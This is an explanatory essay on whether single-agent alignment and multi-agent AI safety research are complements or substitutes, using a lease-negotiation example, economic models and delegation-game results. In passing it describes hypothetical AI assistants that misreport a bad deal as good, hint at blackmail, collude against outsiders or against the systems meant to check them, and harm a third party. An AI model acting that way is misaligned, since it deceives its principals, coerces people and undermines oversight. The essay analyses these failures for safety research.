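# Single-agent alignment and multi-agent safety research: complements or substitutes?

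## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Single-agent alignment research tries to make one AI system faithful to whoever it serves, or to a written specification of how it should behave. Researchers ask whether the system does what its user or developer wants, whether people can predict how it will act, and whether they can stop it when it goes wrong. Multi-agent safety research, a smaller field, deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact, for instance when assistants serving different people bargain with each other, or when the pricing programs of rival firms settle on the same high price. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) judged in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of such harm, that the vast majority of AI safety research had so far concerned a single system, often with a single human.

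Single-agent alignment and multi-agent safety research draw on the same pool of researchers and money, so it matters how progress in one changes the value of the other. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the value of an additional unit of the other, and substitutes when it lowers that value. People disagree about which term fits these two fields, partly because they use the same words for different things.

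### Two assistants and one lease

Suppose a baker's lease on her shop runs out in a month, and she and her landlord each tell an AI assistant to negotiate a new one. The baker would pay up to $2,600 a month rather than move, and the landlord would accept as little as $2,000 rather than look for another tenant. Neither knows the other's limit. The baker and the landlord are the principals, meaning the people or organisations an AI system acts for.

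An assistant can fail its own principal in many ways. The landlord's assistant may have learned in training to treat a signed contract as success, and so agree to $1,900 and tell him it is a good deal. The baker's assistant may reveal her limit because the other side asked politely. Alignment research aims to remove such faults. Suppose it succeeds, so that each assistant tries to get the lease its user wants, reports honestly and stops when told to.

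The negotiation can still end badly. The landlord's assistant might make a final offer of $2,500 and the baker's assistant one of $2,100, each guessing that the other will give way. If neither does, the baker moves out and the landlord has an empty shop, although any rent between $2,000 and $2,600 would have suited both of them better. The landlord's assistant might instead discover that the baker's oven has no permit and hint that it could report the baker to inspectors. Or the two assistants might agree on $2,300, with a clause that moves the flour deliveries to four in the morning, under the bedroom of an upstairs tenant whom neither assistant represents.

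No assistant disobeyed anyone in these endings. Still, a very faithful one might have avoided some of them, for example by checking with the landlord before issuing a final demand. One point of disagreement is how many such endings faithfulness would prevent.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the narrow meaning in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A system has intent alignment if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". The word "trying" separates motive from skill. If the baker's assistant misreads a clause in good faith and costs her a month's rent, it is intent aligned but bad at its job. Much of negotiating well is skill, such as spotting a bluff or making a promise that a stranger's assistant has reason to believe. A fully intent-aligned assistant can lack these skills, and it could acquire them from general progress in AI without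 help from either kind of safety researcher.

Christiano's definition mentions only "you", so it leaves out the upstairs tenant. Value alignment is broader. A value-aligned system pursues what is good for people generally, which can mean refusing its principal, so a value-aligned assistant might reject the delivery clause even if the landlord insisted on it. Hammond and colleagues call these the "thin" and "thick" readings of alignment. They report that the thin one has become more dominant, although earlier authors and some current ones mean the thick one.

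How we read "alignment is solved" affects the answer to the whole question. In the thick sense, systems already care about each other's users, which leaves less for multi-agent research to do (though not nothing, since well-meaning agents can still get in each other's way). In the thin sense, the baker and the landlord each have a loyal assistant, and more of that work remains.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

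Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how much the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to reach it together. In the lease case, the two sides might settle every term and then miss the deadline because each assistant was waiting for the other to send the final draft. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One copy learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, the other an Indian rule of moving left. Another model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 afterwards. The experiment shows that two systems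 can each follow their own training correctly and still fail as a pair. It does not estimate how often this would happen on real roads, because the experimenters deliberately trained the two copies on conflicting rules.

In this taxonomy, conflict is any outcome short of the Pareto frontier among agents whose interests partly overlap and partly diverge. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The empty shop is an example, because both principals lost something they could have kept, and so is a fishing ground that its users have depleted. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are old, and current ones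 may do much better or fail differently.

Threats fit the definition awkwardly. Suppose the remark about inspectors works and the baker pays $2,590. Both parties still prefer this lease to none, and no change of rent could help one without hurting the other, so the outcome lies on the frontier. Yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as examples of conflict. The definition more easily covers a threat that fails, or one that took many resources to make, than a threat that succeeds and took few.

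Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and it typically happens in secret and harms someone else. The standard case is price-fixing. AI systems can collude without anything like a plan. Pricing programs, for example, may learn that keeping prices high together is profitable, even if no developer intended it. Hammond and colleagues also include agents that work together when people were relying on them to check each other, as when one AI system reviews another's output. The four-o'clock deliveries resemble collusion, but they are milder and done in the open.

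Collusion, unlike miscoordination, falls partly under each of the two research programmes. Agents that collude against their principals, the people they serve, are misaligned, and better alignment of each agent might prevent this, but agents that collude against outsiders may be serving their principals extremely well.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though they expect some risk to remain where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want and more capable agents may make matters worse. An answer to the report's question that holds for one of the three failures may therefore not hold for the others.

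### Vertical and horizontal, single and multi

Two papers from 2020 had already tried to define this area. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished "vertical" coordination problems, in which a clear principal's wishes take priority over the machine's, from "horizontal" ones, in which several principals have preferences that all deserve weight. The relation between the landlord and his assistant is vertical, while the relation between the landlord's side and the baker's side is horizontal.

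On this view, alignment belongs to the vertical axis and lies largely outside Cooperative AI, which takes agents' preferences as given. Cooperative AI studies the abilities that help agents satisfy those preferences: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments that others can trust, and building institutions. Dafoe and colleagues added that a successfully aligned system and its human have purely common interests, which makes the pair an edge case among cooperation problems. They also expected machines to take over more of the horizontal dealings between people, as fully self-driving cars would. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) later formalized this picture mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

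*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the use of AI as delegation and classifies it by the number of human stakeholders, which is always named first, and the number of AI systems.

| Type of delegation | Who delegates to what | In the lease case |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder, one system | The landlord asks his assistant to check a draft for risks |
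| Single/multi | One stakeholder, several systems | The landlord gives the rent to one assistant and the repair clauses to another |
| Multi/single | Several stakeholders, one system | Baker and landlord ask one AI mediator to propose terms |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders, several systems | Baker and landlord each send an assistant |

A "single" stakeholder can be a company or a government, provided it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when an institution is united enough. They also allowed that it may sometimes be better to regard a cluster of AI systems as one system.

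The two schemes do not match exactly. An AI mediator that serves both parties faces a horizontal problem because two sets of preferences count, but there is no second AI system for it to conflict or collude with. A landlord with two AI assistants is the only principal, but the assistants can miscoordinate or collude against him. Multi-agent safety research covers the types with several AI systems, whoever they serve. Cooperative AI focuses mainly on the types with several principals. Multi/multi delegation belongs to both fields, and most of the argument about complements and substitutes concerns that type.

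Critch and Krueger expected the world to end up in that last row. Once people learn how one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a financial motive to sell copies, and competitors will have a motive to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, success with single/single delegation tends to lead to multi/multi delegation.

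### A question about the next unit of work

Hammond and colleagues conclude, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, can still bring about disastrous outcomes together. If so, some multi-agent work would be worth doing even if alignment were solved. But this does not tell us whether solving alignment would raise or lower the value of that work, which could lose most of its value and still keep some.

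The question is therefore about marginal value, which is how much a little more of something helps given what is already in place. For example, if a researcher spends one more year on a protocol that lets assistants prove to each other that an offer is genuine, does some progress on alignment make that year's work do more good or less?

The lease example supports both answers. The protocol is worth little if the assistants do not care what their users want, because it then helps them strike bargains that nobody asked for. With faithful assistants, the same protocol produces leases that the baker and the landlord are glad to sign. But faithful assistants that are capable enough might devise such a protocol themselves, or advise their users to hire a mediator, in which case the researcher's year was largely wasted. People who lean towards different answers mostly disagree about how capable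 and widespread aligned systems will be, what their owners will ask of them, and whether any work on cooperation could matter if alignment fails.

They also differ over how well people would manage by themselves. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view, in which people with powerful, obedient AI systems would coordinate their use by ordinary, non-technical means. They supported it with the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. They cited two examples for the pessimistic view: the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and sent prices plunging, and the First World War, in which military technology had advanced beyond the judgement of those commanding it. They declined to predict which view would prove right. They recommended thinking in technical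 detail about multi/multi delegation anyway, because the solutions would have to exist before the world became unstable enough to need them.

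## What complement and substitute mean for two lines of research

### The economist's definition

Two inputs are complements, by the test in the opening section, if more of one raises the value of more of the other. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994), an essay on Japanese business, credits this test to the economist Francis Edgeworth. For example, a steel plant and a railway that can carry its steel each make the other worth more. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) mentions this pair, from an older story about developing countries, as a case of complementary investments. Price theory commonly uses a different test, under which two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces the use of the other. Research programmes can't be compared that way because their results have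 no unit price, but Edgeworth's test depends only on results.

To state this exactly, let each research programme stand at a low or a high level, and let f be the value of the outcome. The two programmes are complements when

f(high, high) + f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) + f(low, high).

A function is supermodular if raising both inputs together gains at least as much as the sum of the gains from raising each alone. If progress varies smoothly with both inputs, this is equivalent to the mixed second derivative being non-negative. That derivative, called the cross-effect, measures how the return to one input changes as the other grows. The two research programmes are complements if the cross-effect is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, neither programme changes the value of the other.

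The definition is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. If alignment progress raises the value of multi-agent work, then multi-agent progress raises the value of alignment work by the same amount. The two fields can be complements even if each has diminishing returns, so that, for example, the tenth cooperation researcher achieves less than the first.

The two fields compete for staff and money, but this does not determine whether they are complements or substitutes. Steel plants and railways also compete for a poor country's savings, and they are still complements.

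### Four possible outcomes

In a simple model, researchers either solve intent alignment or do not, and either solve the problems of interaction among AI systems or do not. They solve alignment with probability *a* and, independently, the interaction problems with probability *m*. Each of the four possible outcomes needs a value.

| | Interaction problems solved | Interaction problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|
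| **Alignment solved** | 1 | *x* |
| **Alignment unsolved** | *y* | *z* |

The values measure preferences over gambles. If solving neither problem has the value *z* = 0 and solving both has the value 1, then *x* = 0.9 means being indifferent between solving alignment alone and taking a lottery with a 90% chance of solving both problems and a 10% chance of solving neither. A negative value means an outcome worse than solving neither.

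The expected value of the future is the average of the four outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

V = *am* + *a*(1 − *m*)*x* + (1 − *a*)*my* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)*z*.

Solving the interaction problems does good in two ways. If alignment has succeeded, it moves the outcome from *x* to 1, a gain of 1 − *x*. If alignment has failed, it moves the outcome from *z* to *y*, a gain of *y* − *z*. The marginal value of *m* is the average of these gains:

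*a*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*)(*y* − *z*).

Now let alignment become more likely. The first gain gets more weight and the second gets less, so the marginal value of *m* changes at the rate (1 − *x*) − (*y* − *z*), which is

1 − *x* − *y* + *z*.

This is the cross-effect. When *z* is 0, the two programmes are complements if *x* + *y* is less than 1 and substitutes if it is more than 1.

The post *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, which mostly replicates unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook, presents a larger model of the same kind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) In that model, each of many agents either shares "our values" or does not, and is either cooperative or not. The model separates cooperation work meant for agents that share our values from cooperation work meant for agents that do not. The value of the first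 is proportional to the probability that the agent in question shares our values, and the value of the second to the probability that it does not. The terms *a*(1 − *x*) and (1 − *a*)(*y* − *z*) have the same structure.

*m* includes projects that may respond to alignment in opposite ways. Work that helps only loyal assistants bargain becomes more valuable as *a* rises, while a method for keeping misaligned systems from fighting each other becomes less valuable. Multi-agent safety research as a whole may therefore be a complement while some projects within it are substitutes.

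### Three sets of numbers

Nobody has measured *x* or *y*. The values below are illustrations, chosen to show how much turns on them, and *z* is 0 throughout.

| | *x* | *y* | Cross-effect | Marginal value of *m* when *a* = 0.2 | Marginal value of *m* when *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps alone | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Alignment does most of the job | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
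| Alignment alone backfires | −0.5 | 0.1 | +1.4 | 0.38 | 1.22 |

If neither field helps alone, V is *a* times *m*, and the marginal value of multi-agent work equals the chance that alignment succeeds. Someone with this view should put the next researcher into whichever field is further behind, if progress takes equal effort in both. At *a* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5, raising *a* by one percentage point adds five times as much value as raising *m* by one, although the two are perfect complements. A funder can use the cross-effect to work out how her choice should change as the other field advances, but not to choose which field to support today.

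Suppose instead that alignment alone would secure most of the value. In the lease example, loyal assistants would nearly always find a rent that suits both the baker and the landlord, with or without special protocols. Good protocols would also do some good between disloyal assistants, for example by ruling out blackmail. In this case, success in either line of research leaves less for the other to add. The value of multi-agent work falls as alignment becomes more likely, but even if alignment were certain, solving the interaction problems would still be worth 0.1.

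Under the backfire numbers, obedient AI without any means of keeping the peace is worse than unreliable AI. The landlord's assistant, for example, may be an excellent blackmailer because it is loyal. The marginal value of alignment progress is then 0.9*m* − 0.5(1 − *m*), or 1.4*m* − 0.5, so more alignment lowers the expected value of the future if *m*, the chance of solving the interaction problems, is below about 0.36.

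### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied extreme versions of this problem in public goods, such as flood defences that protect everyone behind them. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city under attack, whose defence may depend on the total effort put into one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, the height of the highest one.

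Here the two contributions are success in alignment and success in multi-agent safety. Under the weakest-link rule, either success alone is worth nothing, so *x* and *y* are 0 and the cross-effect is +1. Under the best-shot rule, either success alone gives the full value, so *x* and *y* are 1 and the cross-effect is −1. If each success adds half the value, regardless of the other, the cross-effect is 0.

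Other rules fall between these. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. The weakest-link rule gives all the weight to the smallest, and the plain sum weights all of them equally. With two contributions, let the smaller have weight 1 and the larger weight *w*, and rescale so that two successes are worth 1. Either success alone is then worth *w*/(1 + *w*), and the cross-effect is (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). At *w* = 0.5, a lone success is worth a third and the cross-effect is +1/3. Someone who thinks that safety is "mostly" a chain with weak links should therefore expect complements, but weaker ones than under the pure weakest-link rule. Later economists studied the intermediate cases as "weaker link" and "better shot", as in *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007).

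Diminishing returns to total effort, by contrast, push the two lines of research toward being substitutes. Varian lets the probability that a system works depend on combined effort, with each further unit adding less than the last. If alignment and multi-agent research simply add up to "safety effort", more of one reduces the value of further work on the other, even though the two do different work. The plain sum therefore gives a cross-effect of zero only if every unit of effort is worth the same.

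Hirshleifer himself was interested in how much people contribute, and he showed that they contribute too little under the best-shot rule and that the shortfall is much milder under the weakest-link rule. Varian's analysis explains why. When only the best contribution counts, the others can leave the work to the strongest contributor, whereas under the weakest-link rule each person gains by matching the other's effort until the extra effort is no longer worthwhile. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment where people contributed in turn, and report that the results strongly confirmed them.

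How far each field is likely to get depends partly on whose contributions are needed. An alignment method that one company discovers and publishes is close to a best-shot good, where one success is enough for everyone. Every company can then use the method, so each has some reason to wait for another to find it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors still have an interest in collaborating on certain safety research, because some advances give little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Once invented, cooperation protocols look more like a weakest-link good, where the benefit depends on every party taking part. For example, a method for proving that an offer is genuine doesn't help a baker's AI assistant if the landlord's assistant doesn't use it.

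### Where intuition gets the sign wrong

Alignment and multi-agent safety must be complements if either one alone is worthless, but not if the best outcome merely requires both. People often infer that they are complements from the claim that they are "both necessary", which could mean either thing. With *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.5, for example, the best outcome requires both, yet the two are substitutes. If Hammond and colleagues are right that alignment is not enough, *x* is below 1, but whether the two are complements or substitutes also depends on how far below 1 it is and on how large *y* is.

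Alignment can make things worse and still make multi-agent work more valuable, as it does with the backfire numbers. If *m* is 0.2 and the chance of alignment rises from 0.2 to 0.8, expected value falls by about 0.13, while the marginal value of multi-agent work more than triples, from 0.38 to 1.22. Complements often behave like this. Milgrom and Roberts argue in their 1994 essay that foreign firms that copied single features of Japanese business often got poor results because the features supported each other, whereas some that adopted many at once succeeded. They warn that adopting part of a good system can leave an organisation worse off than adopting none of it. Complementarity is symmetric, so with these numbers a pessimist about alignment also has a reason to want cooperation research first, since enough of it would make alignment beneficial instead of harmful.

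If problems can be partly solved, the sign can also depend on the size of the step. This can't happen in the four-outcome model, where a problem is either solved or not. Suppose the value of the outcome is as follows.

| | No interaction work | Half done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No alignment** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Half done** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Complete** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both programmes are necessary here, since a zero in either gives zero overall. From nothing to complete, the cross-effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. From half done to complete, it is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.7 = −0.1. The programmes are therefore complements for someone asking whether civilisation needs both, but mild substitutes for a funder deciding on the last half of the work. Milgrom and Roberts allow choices with only two levels, but caution that leaving out important alternatives might invalidate the analysis. *Comparing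 Alignment to other AGI interventions* raises a similar worry about alignment. Increasing the share of agents with our values from 50% to 95% may make bargaining more stable, but increasing it from 0% to 1% may be destabilising because it adds another faction.

Finally, two people can rank the four outcomes identically and disagree about the sign of the cross-effect. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1 with both lines of research, 0.4 with alignment only, 0.4 with interaction only and 0.1 with neither. The cross-effect is 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = +0.3. But someone who regards every tenfold loss as equally bad would measure the outcomes by their logarithms, which gives a cross-effect of about −0.2. Milgrom and Roberts observed in 1990 that supermodularity depends on the scale of the payoffs, not only their order, and applied this to a model of companies racing for a patent, which is supermodular in logarithms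 but not in its original form. For the question here, the scale should reflect the gambles a person would accept, as described above. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether the two lines of research are complements or substitutes, because they differ in how much risk they would run with the future.

### Payoff, research cost and deployment

So far alignment has changed only how much it matters to solve interaction problems. This is the payoff effect, and the cross-effect 1 − *x* − *y* + *z* measures it. But a funder pays for a researcher's year, and the value of a year also depends on how much it achieves. Let *k* be the amount that one more year of multi-agent work adds to *m*. The value of that year is

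*k* × [*a*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*)(*y* − *z*)].

Alignment progress may change *k* (the research-cost effect). For example, a protocol for assistants to prove their good faith might need tools for checking what a model intends, which alignment researchers are more likely to build. *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture notes by Yildiz, similarly distinguishes activities that are complementary because one enables the other from those that are complementary because one makes the other more profitable.

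The research-cost effect can outweigh the payoff effect. In the earlier example with *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.5, raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the marginal value of *m* from 0.42 to 0.18. But if the same alignment progress lets a year of multi-agent work raise *m* by more than about 2.3 times as much as before, that year becomes more valuable. The assumption of independent chances also leaves out that *a* and *m* will tend to rise together if alignment research makes interaction problems easier.

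The deployment effect concerns how many AI systems are in use and who runs them. People hand more of their affairs to assistants they can trust, so alignment may increase the number of negotiations between machines. It may also put capable assistants in the hands of people with worse intentions. Suppose unsolved interaction problems cause a loss of 0.1 at today's level of use, so *x* is 0.9, and reliable AI raises the loss to 0.5. Then *x* falls to 0.5 and, if *y* is also 0.5, the cross-effect moves from −0.4 to zero. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis, that success with one person and one system leads to many of both, is a claim about deployment.

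Most of the arguments people make about the two fields are arguments about one of these quantities.

| Claim | What it concerns | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful agents can still leave their principals badly off, as in the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues | Lower *x* | Complements |
| Alignment training that works on one model weakens when models work as a team | Lower *x* | Complements |
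| Aligned systems get into conflicts that no principal wanted | Lower *x* | Complements |
| People use obedient AI to fight, seize power or race | Lower *x*, perhaps below 0, and deployment | Complements |
| Aligned systems will solve cooperation problems for us | Higher *x*, and less for a human researcher's year to add | Substitutes |
| Alignment methods make cooperation research easier | Research cost | Complements |
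| Cooperation research does good even among misaligned systems | Higher *y* | Substitutes |
| Misaligned systems use cooperative skills to collude | Lower *y*, perhaps below *z* | Complements |

The claim that aligned systems will solve cooperation problems for us is easy to count twice. The value *x* describes a world in which people have solved alignment but have not solved the interaction problems beforehand, so it should already include whatever the aligned systems then do about those problems. If they would devise good protocols within a week, *x* is close to 1.

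People often defend multi-agent research by arguing that it would help even if alignment failed. If they are right, *y* is higher, which makes the research more valuable at every level of *a* below 1. But a higher *y* also lowers the cross-effect, so the two fields look more like substitutes. If teaching agents to cooperate instead helps misaligned ones collude against people, *y* falls below *z*. This raises the cross-effect, and cooperation research does harm unless alignment is likely enough to succeed. With *x* = 0.5, *y* = −0.5 and *z* = 0, the marginal value of cooperation research is *a* − 0.5. The two fields are then strong complements, and cooperation research is worth doing only if alignment has a better than even chance of success.

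## Why faithful agents can still fail their principals: delegation games

Whether the two lines of research are complements depends largely on the value of alignment without any progress on interaction problems (*x* above). Sourbut and colleagues built a mathematical model, the delegation game, that shows how this value can be low. In the model, several people each send an AI system to act for them.

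### Two cars and two passengers

In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their combined choices produce an outcome, which is scored according to both the agents' preferences and the principals'. The agents' payoffs make up the agent game, and the principals' payoffs make up the principal game.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each carry one passenger and can take either the autobahn or a beachfront road. Each car's objective assigns 6 to the autobahn and 2 to the beachfront road, minus a congestion penalty if both cars choose the same road. The passengers have their own preferences.

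| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. This is the agent game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. The passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. If the first car had taken the beachfront road, they would have got 4 and 6.

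In the example, control fails when the first car takes the autobahn although its passenger would rather see the sea. Cooperation also fails, because the cars end up in the same traffic jam when their combined payoff would be higher on separate roads. "Control" here means only that an agent acts as its principal would want, not that people can contain an AI system or shut it down, as the word often means elsewhere in AI safety.

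### Four measures

Either failure can come from the agents' goals or from how well they pursue them. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define four measures, each from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Multiplying all of a person's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, leaves that person's preferences unchanged, so the comparison first shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs to a common standard. It then converts the distance between them to a score from 0, for exactly opposite preferences, to 1, for identical preferences, including those over gambles. The first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6. This is alignment in the thin sense, since it doesn't consider anyone else's interests.

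An agent's individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that it secures, given what the other agents do. The payoff is measured by the agent's own objective, so an agent can be very capable while pursuing the wrong objective. If the second car takes the beachfront road, the first car's options are worth 6 and 0, and a capability of 0.9 means it gets at least 5.4 on average.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Only agents with identical preferences score 1. The two cars score 1/3.

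Collective capability measures how much better the agents do together than in their worst equilibrium. The cars average 3 when both take the autobahn and 4 when they split up, so a score of 0 leaves them at 3, a score of 0.5 guarantees 3.5 and a score of 1 guarantees 4. The measure is the same whether the agents coordinate by talking, making binding promises or following a norm. Research on cooperation tries to raise this score.

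Such abilities could be part of the game itself, since agents that can all see a shared signal are playing a different game from agents that cannot. The paper keeps them separate from the game to distinguish agents that want the same thing from agents that want different things but can strike a deal.

High scores for the cars do not guarantee high scores for the passengers. With individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5, the cars average at least 3.5 out of 4, but the passengers may average as little as 2.75 out of 5.

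### Loyal, competent agents and a bad result

Suppose two principals each have two options. If both take the first option, each gets 0.99, and if both take the second, each gets 0.01. If they differ, whoever took the second option gets 1 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each principal gets slightly more by taking the second option, whatever the other does, but both end up with almost nothing if both take it.

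Now suppose each principal sends a perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agent. Each agent wants what its principal wants and finds the best reply, so both take the second option and each principal gets 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number, and 0.99 with 1 minus that number, brings the loss as close as we like to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs. This is Lemma 2 of the paper, which proves that such games exist but not that they are common. Delegation does not cause the loss, because two equally rational people playing for themselves would do the same.

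Agents that want nearly the same things as each other can still reach bad outcomes. Lemma 4 relies on the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good. But if both plan to say 100, either gains by saying 99, and the same reasoning applies at every number down to 3. The only equilibrium is for both to say 2. As the number of options grows, the players' preferences become almost identical, while the share of possible welfare they lose approaches 100%.

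Small mistakes can also do great damage when several agents interact. For any margin of error, however small, there are games in which perfect play gives everyone their ideal outcome but play within that margin can leave them close to the worst one. Many games are much more forgiving, according to the paper.

### Whose gains count

If the agents also cooperate perfectly, they maximize their own average payoff. Proposition 3 shows that the outcome is then on the principals' Pareto frontier, though it may not maximize the principals' average payoff.

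For example, suppose the baker and the landlord can sign a long lease, worth 4 to each of them, or a short one, worth 1 to the baker and 6 to the landlord. The long lease has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But suppose the landlord's assistant works with payoffs three times as large as his, 12 for the long lease and 18 for the short one. It is still perfectly aligned with him, because it ranks every lease and every gamble as he does. If the two assistants maximise the average of their own payoffs, they choose the short lease, which averages 9.5 against 8 for the long one.

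The principals are sure to get their highest average payoff only if every agent's payoffs are scaled up or down from its principal's by the same factor, which the paper calls calibration. In a real negotiation, the weight given to each principal's interests might come from the principals' instructions, fair or not, or from the rates at which goods exchange. Across 100,000 simulated games, Sourbut and colleagues found that uneven weights could leave the principals with less than their highest average, even when the agents were perfectly aligned and did as well as possible by their own payoffs. Solving alignment and cooperation therefore does not settle how to divide the gains.

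### A limit on the principals' loss

Theorem 1 combines these results. Let *W* be the principals' average payoff and *w* the agents' average payoff, with a star for the highest average that any set of choices could give. Then

*W*\* − *W* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *Mᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*) + *r* [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The left side is the principals' loss compared with the best they could have had. Each term on the right allows for one source of loss.

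| Term | Source of loss | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| (4*K*/*n*) Σ *Mᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*) | Agents want something other than what their principals want. *IAᵢ* is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *Mᵢ* is the strength of its principal's preferences, *n* is the number of pairs, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. | Every agent is perfectly aligned |
| *w*₀ − *w*ₑ | Agents make individual mistakes. *w*₀ is the agents' average in the worst equilibrium under perfect play, and *w*ₑ is the same figure when agents err as much as their capabilities allow. | Every agent is perfectly capable |
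| (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀) | Agents fail to improve on their worst equilibrium. *CC* is collective capability. | Agents cooperate perfectly, or the worst equilibrium is already the best outcome |
| *R* | Agents' payoffs weight the principals unevenly. | Calibration holds, or all agents want the same thing |

The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. Collective alignment appears only in the last term, but it matters more in Proposition 7, which concerns the gap between the ideal, in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once, and the best available outcome. The lower the collective alignment, the larger this gap can be. For example, if two principals want the same flat, no pair of assistants can get it for both.

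Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. "Necessary" must mean necessary for a guarantee, since particular games can turn out well by luck. Calibrated agents that are individually aligned, capable and good at cooperating give the principals the best available average even if the agents want different things, so collective alignment is needed only to reach the ideal.

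The theorem assumes that we can compare an agent's preferences with what its principal really wants. Real principals have to tell their agents what they want, and they sometimes benefit from lying. If the baker's assistant concedes too easily, the baker may get a lower rent by telling it that her limit is $2,300 rather than $2,600. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) models the instructions that principals give their agents as a separate game. In its analysis, the incentive to lie depends on the gap between the agent's play and the best play its principal could have got from it with a different instruction, rather than the gap between the agent's play and the best possible play. Across 60,000 random games, the first gap was smaller than the second in 58% of cases, and averaged 1.17 against 1.64. An agent can therefore play poorly without giving its principal much reason to mislead it.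 Sourbut and colleagues do not model this game or how principals respond to each other's choice of agent.

### What the random games show

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games, each with about ten outcomes, for each value. For each game, they found the sets of choices that agents with those capabilities might make and averaged the principals' welfare over them.

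The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the authors attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Low collective alignment limited welfare even when everything else was close to ideal. The authors repeated the exercise with games of up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures set at five levels from 0 to 1. The overall pattern held, though the limit in the theorem became looser in larger games and at lower settings.

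These experiments check that the measures behave as intended. They cannot show how much people stand to lose in practice, because the payoffs are random numbers rather than values from real markets or negotiations. They also exclude agents that choose at random between options, because no existing method could find all the relevant equilibria for such agents at scale.

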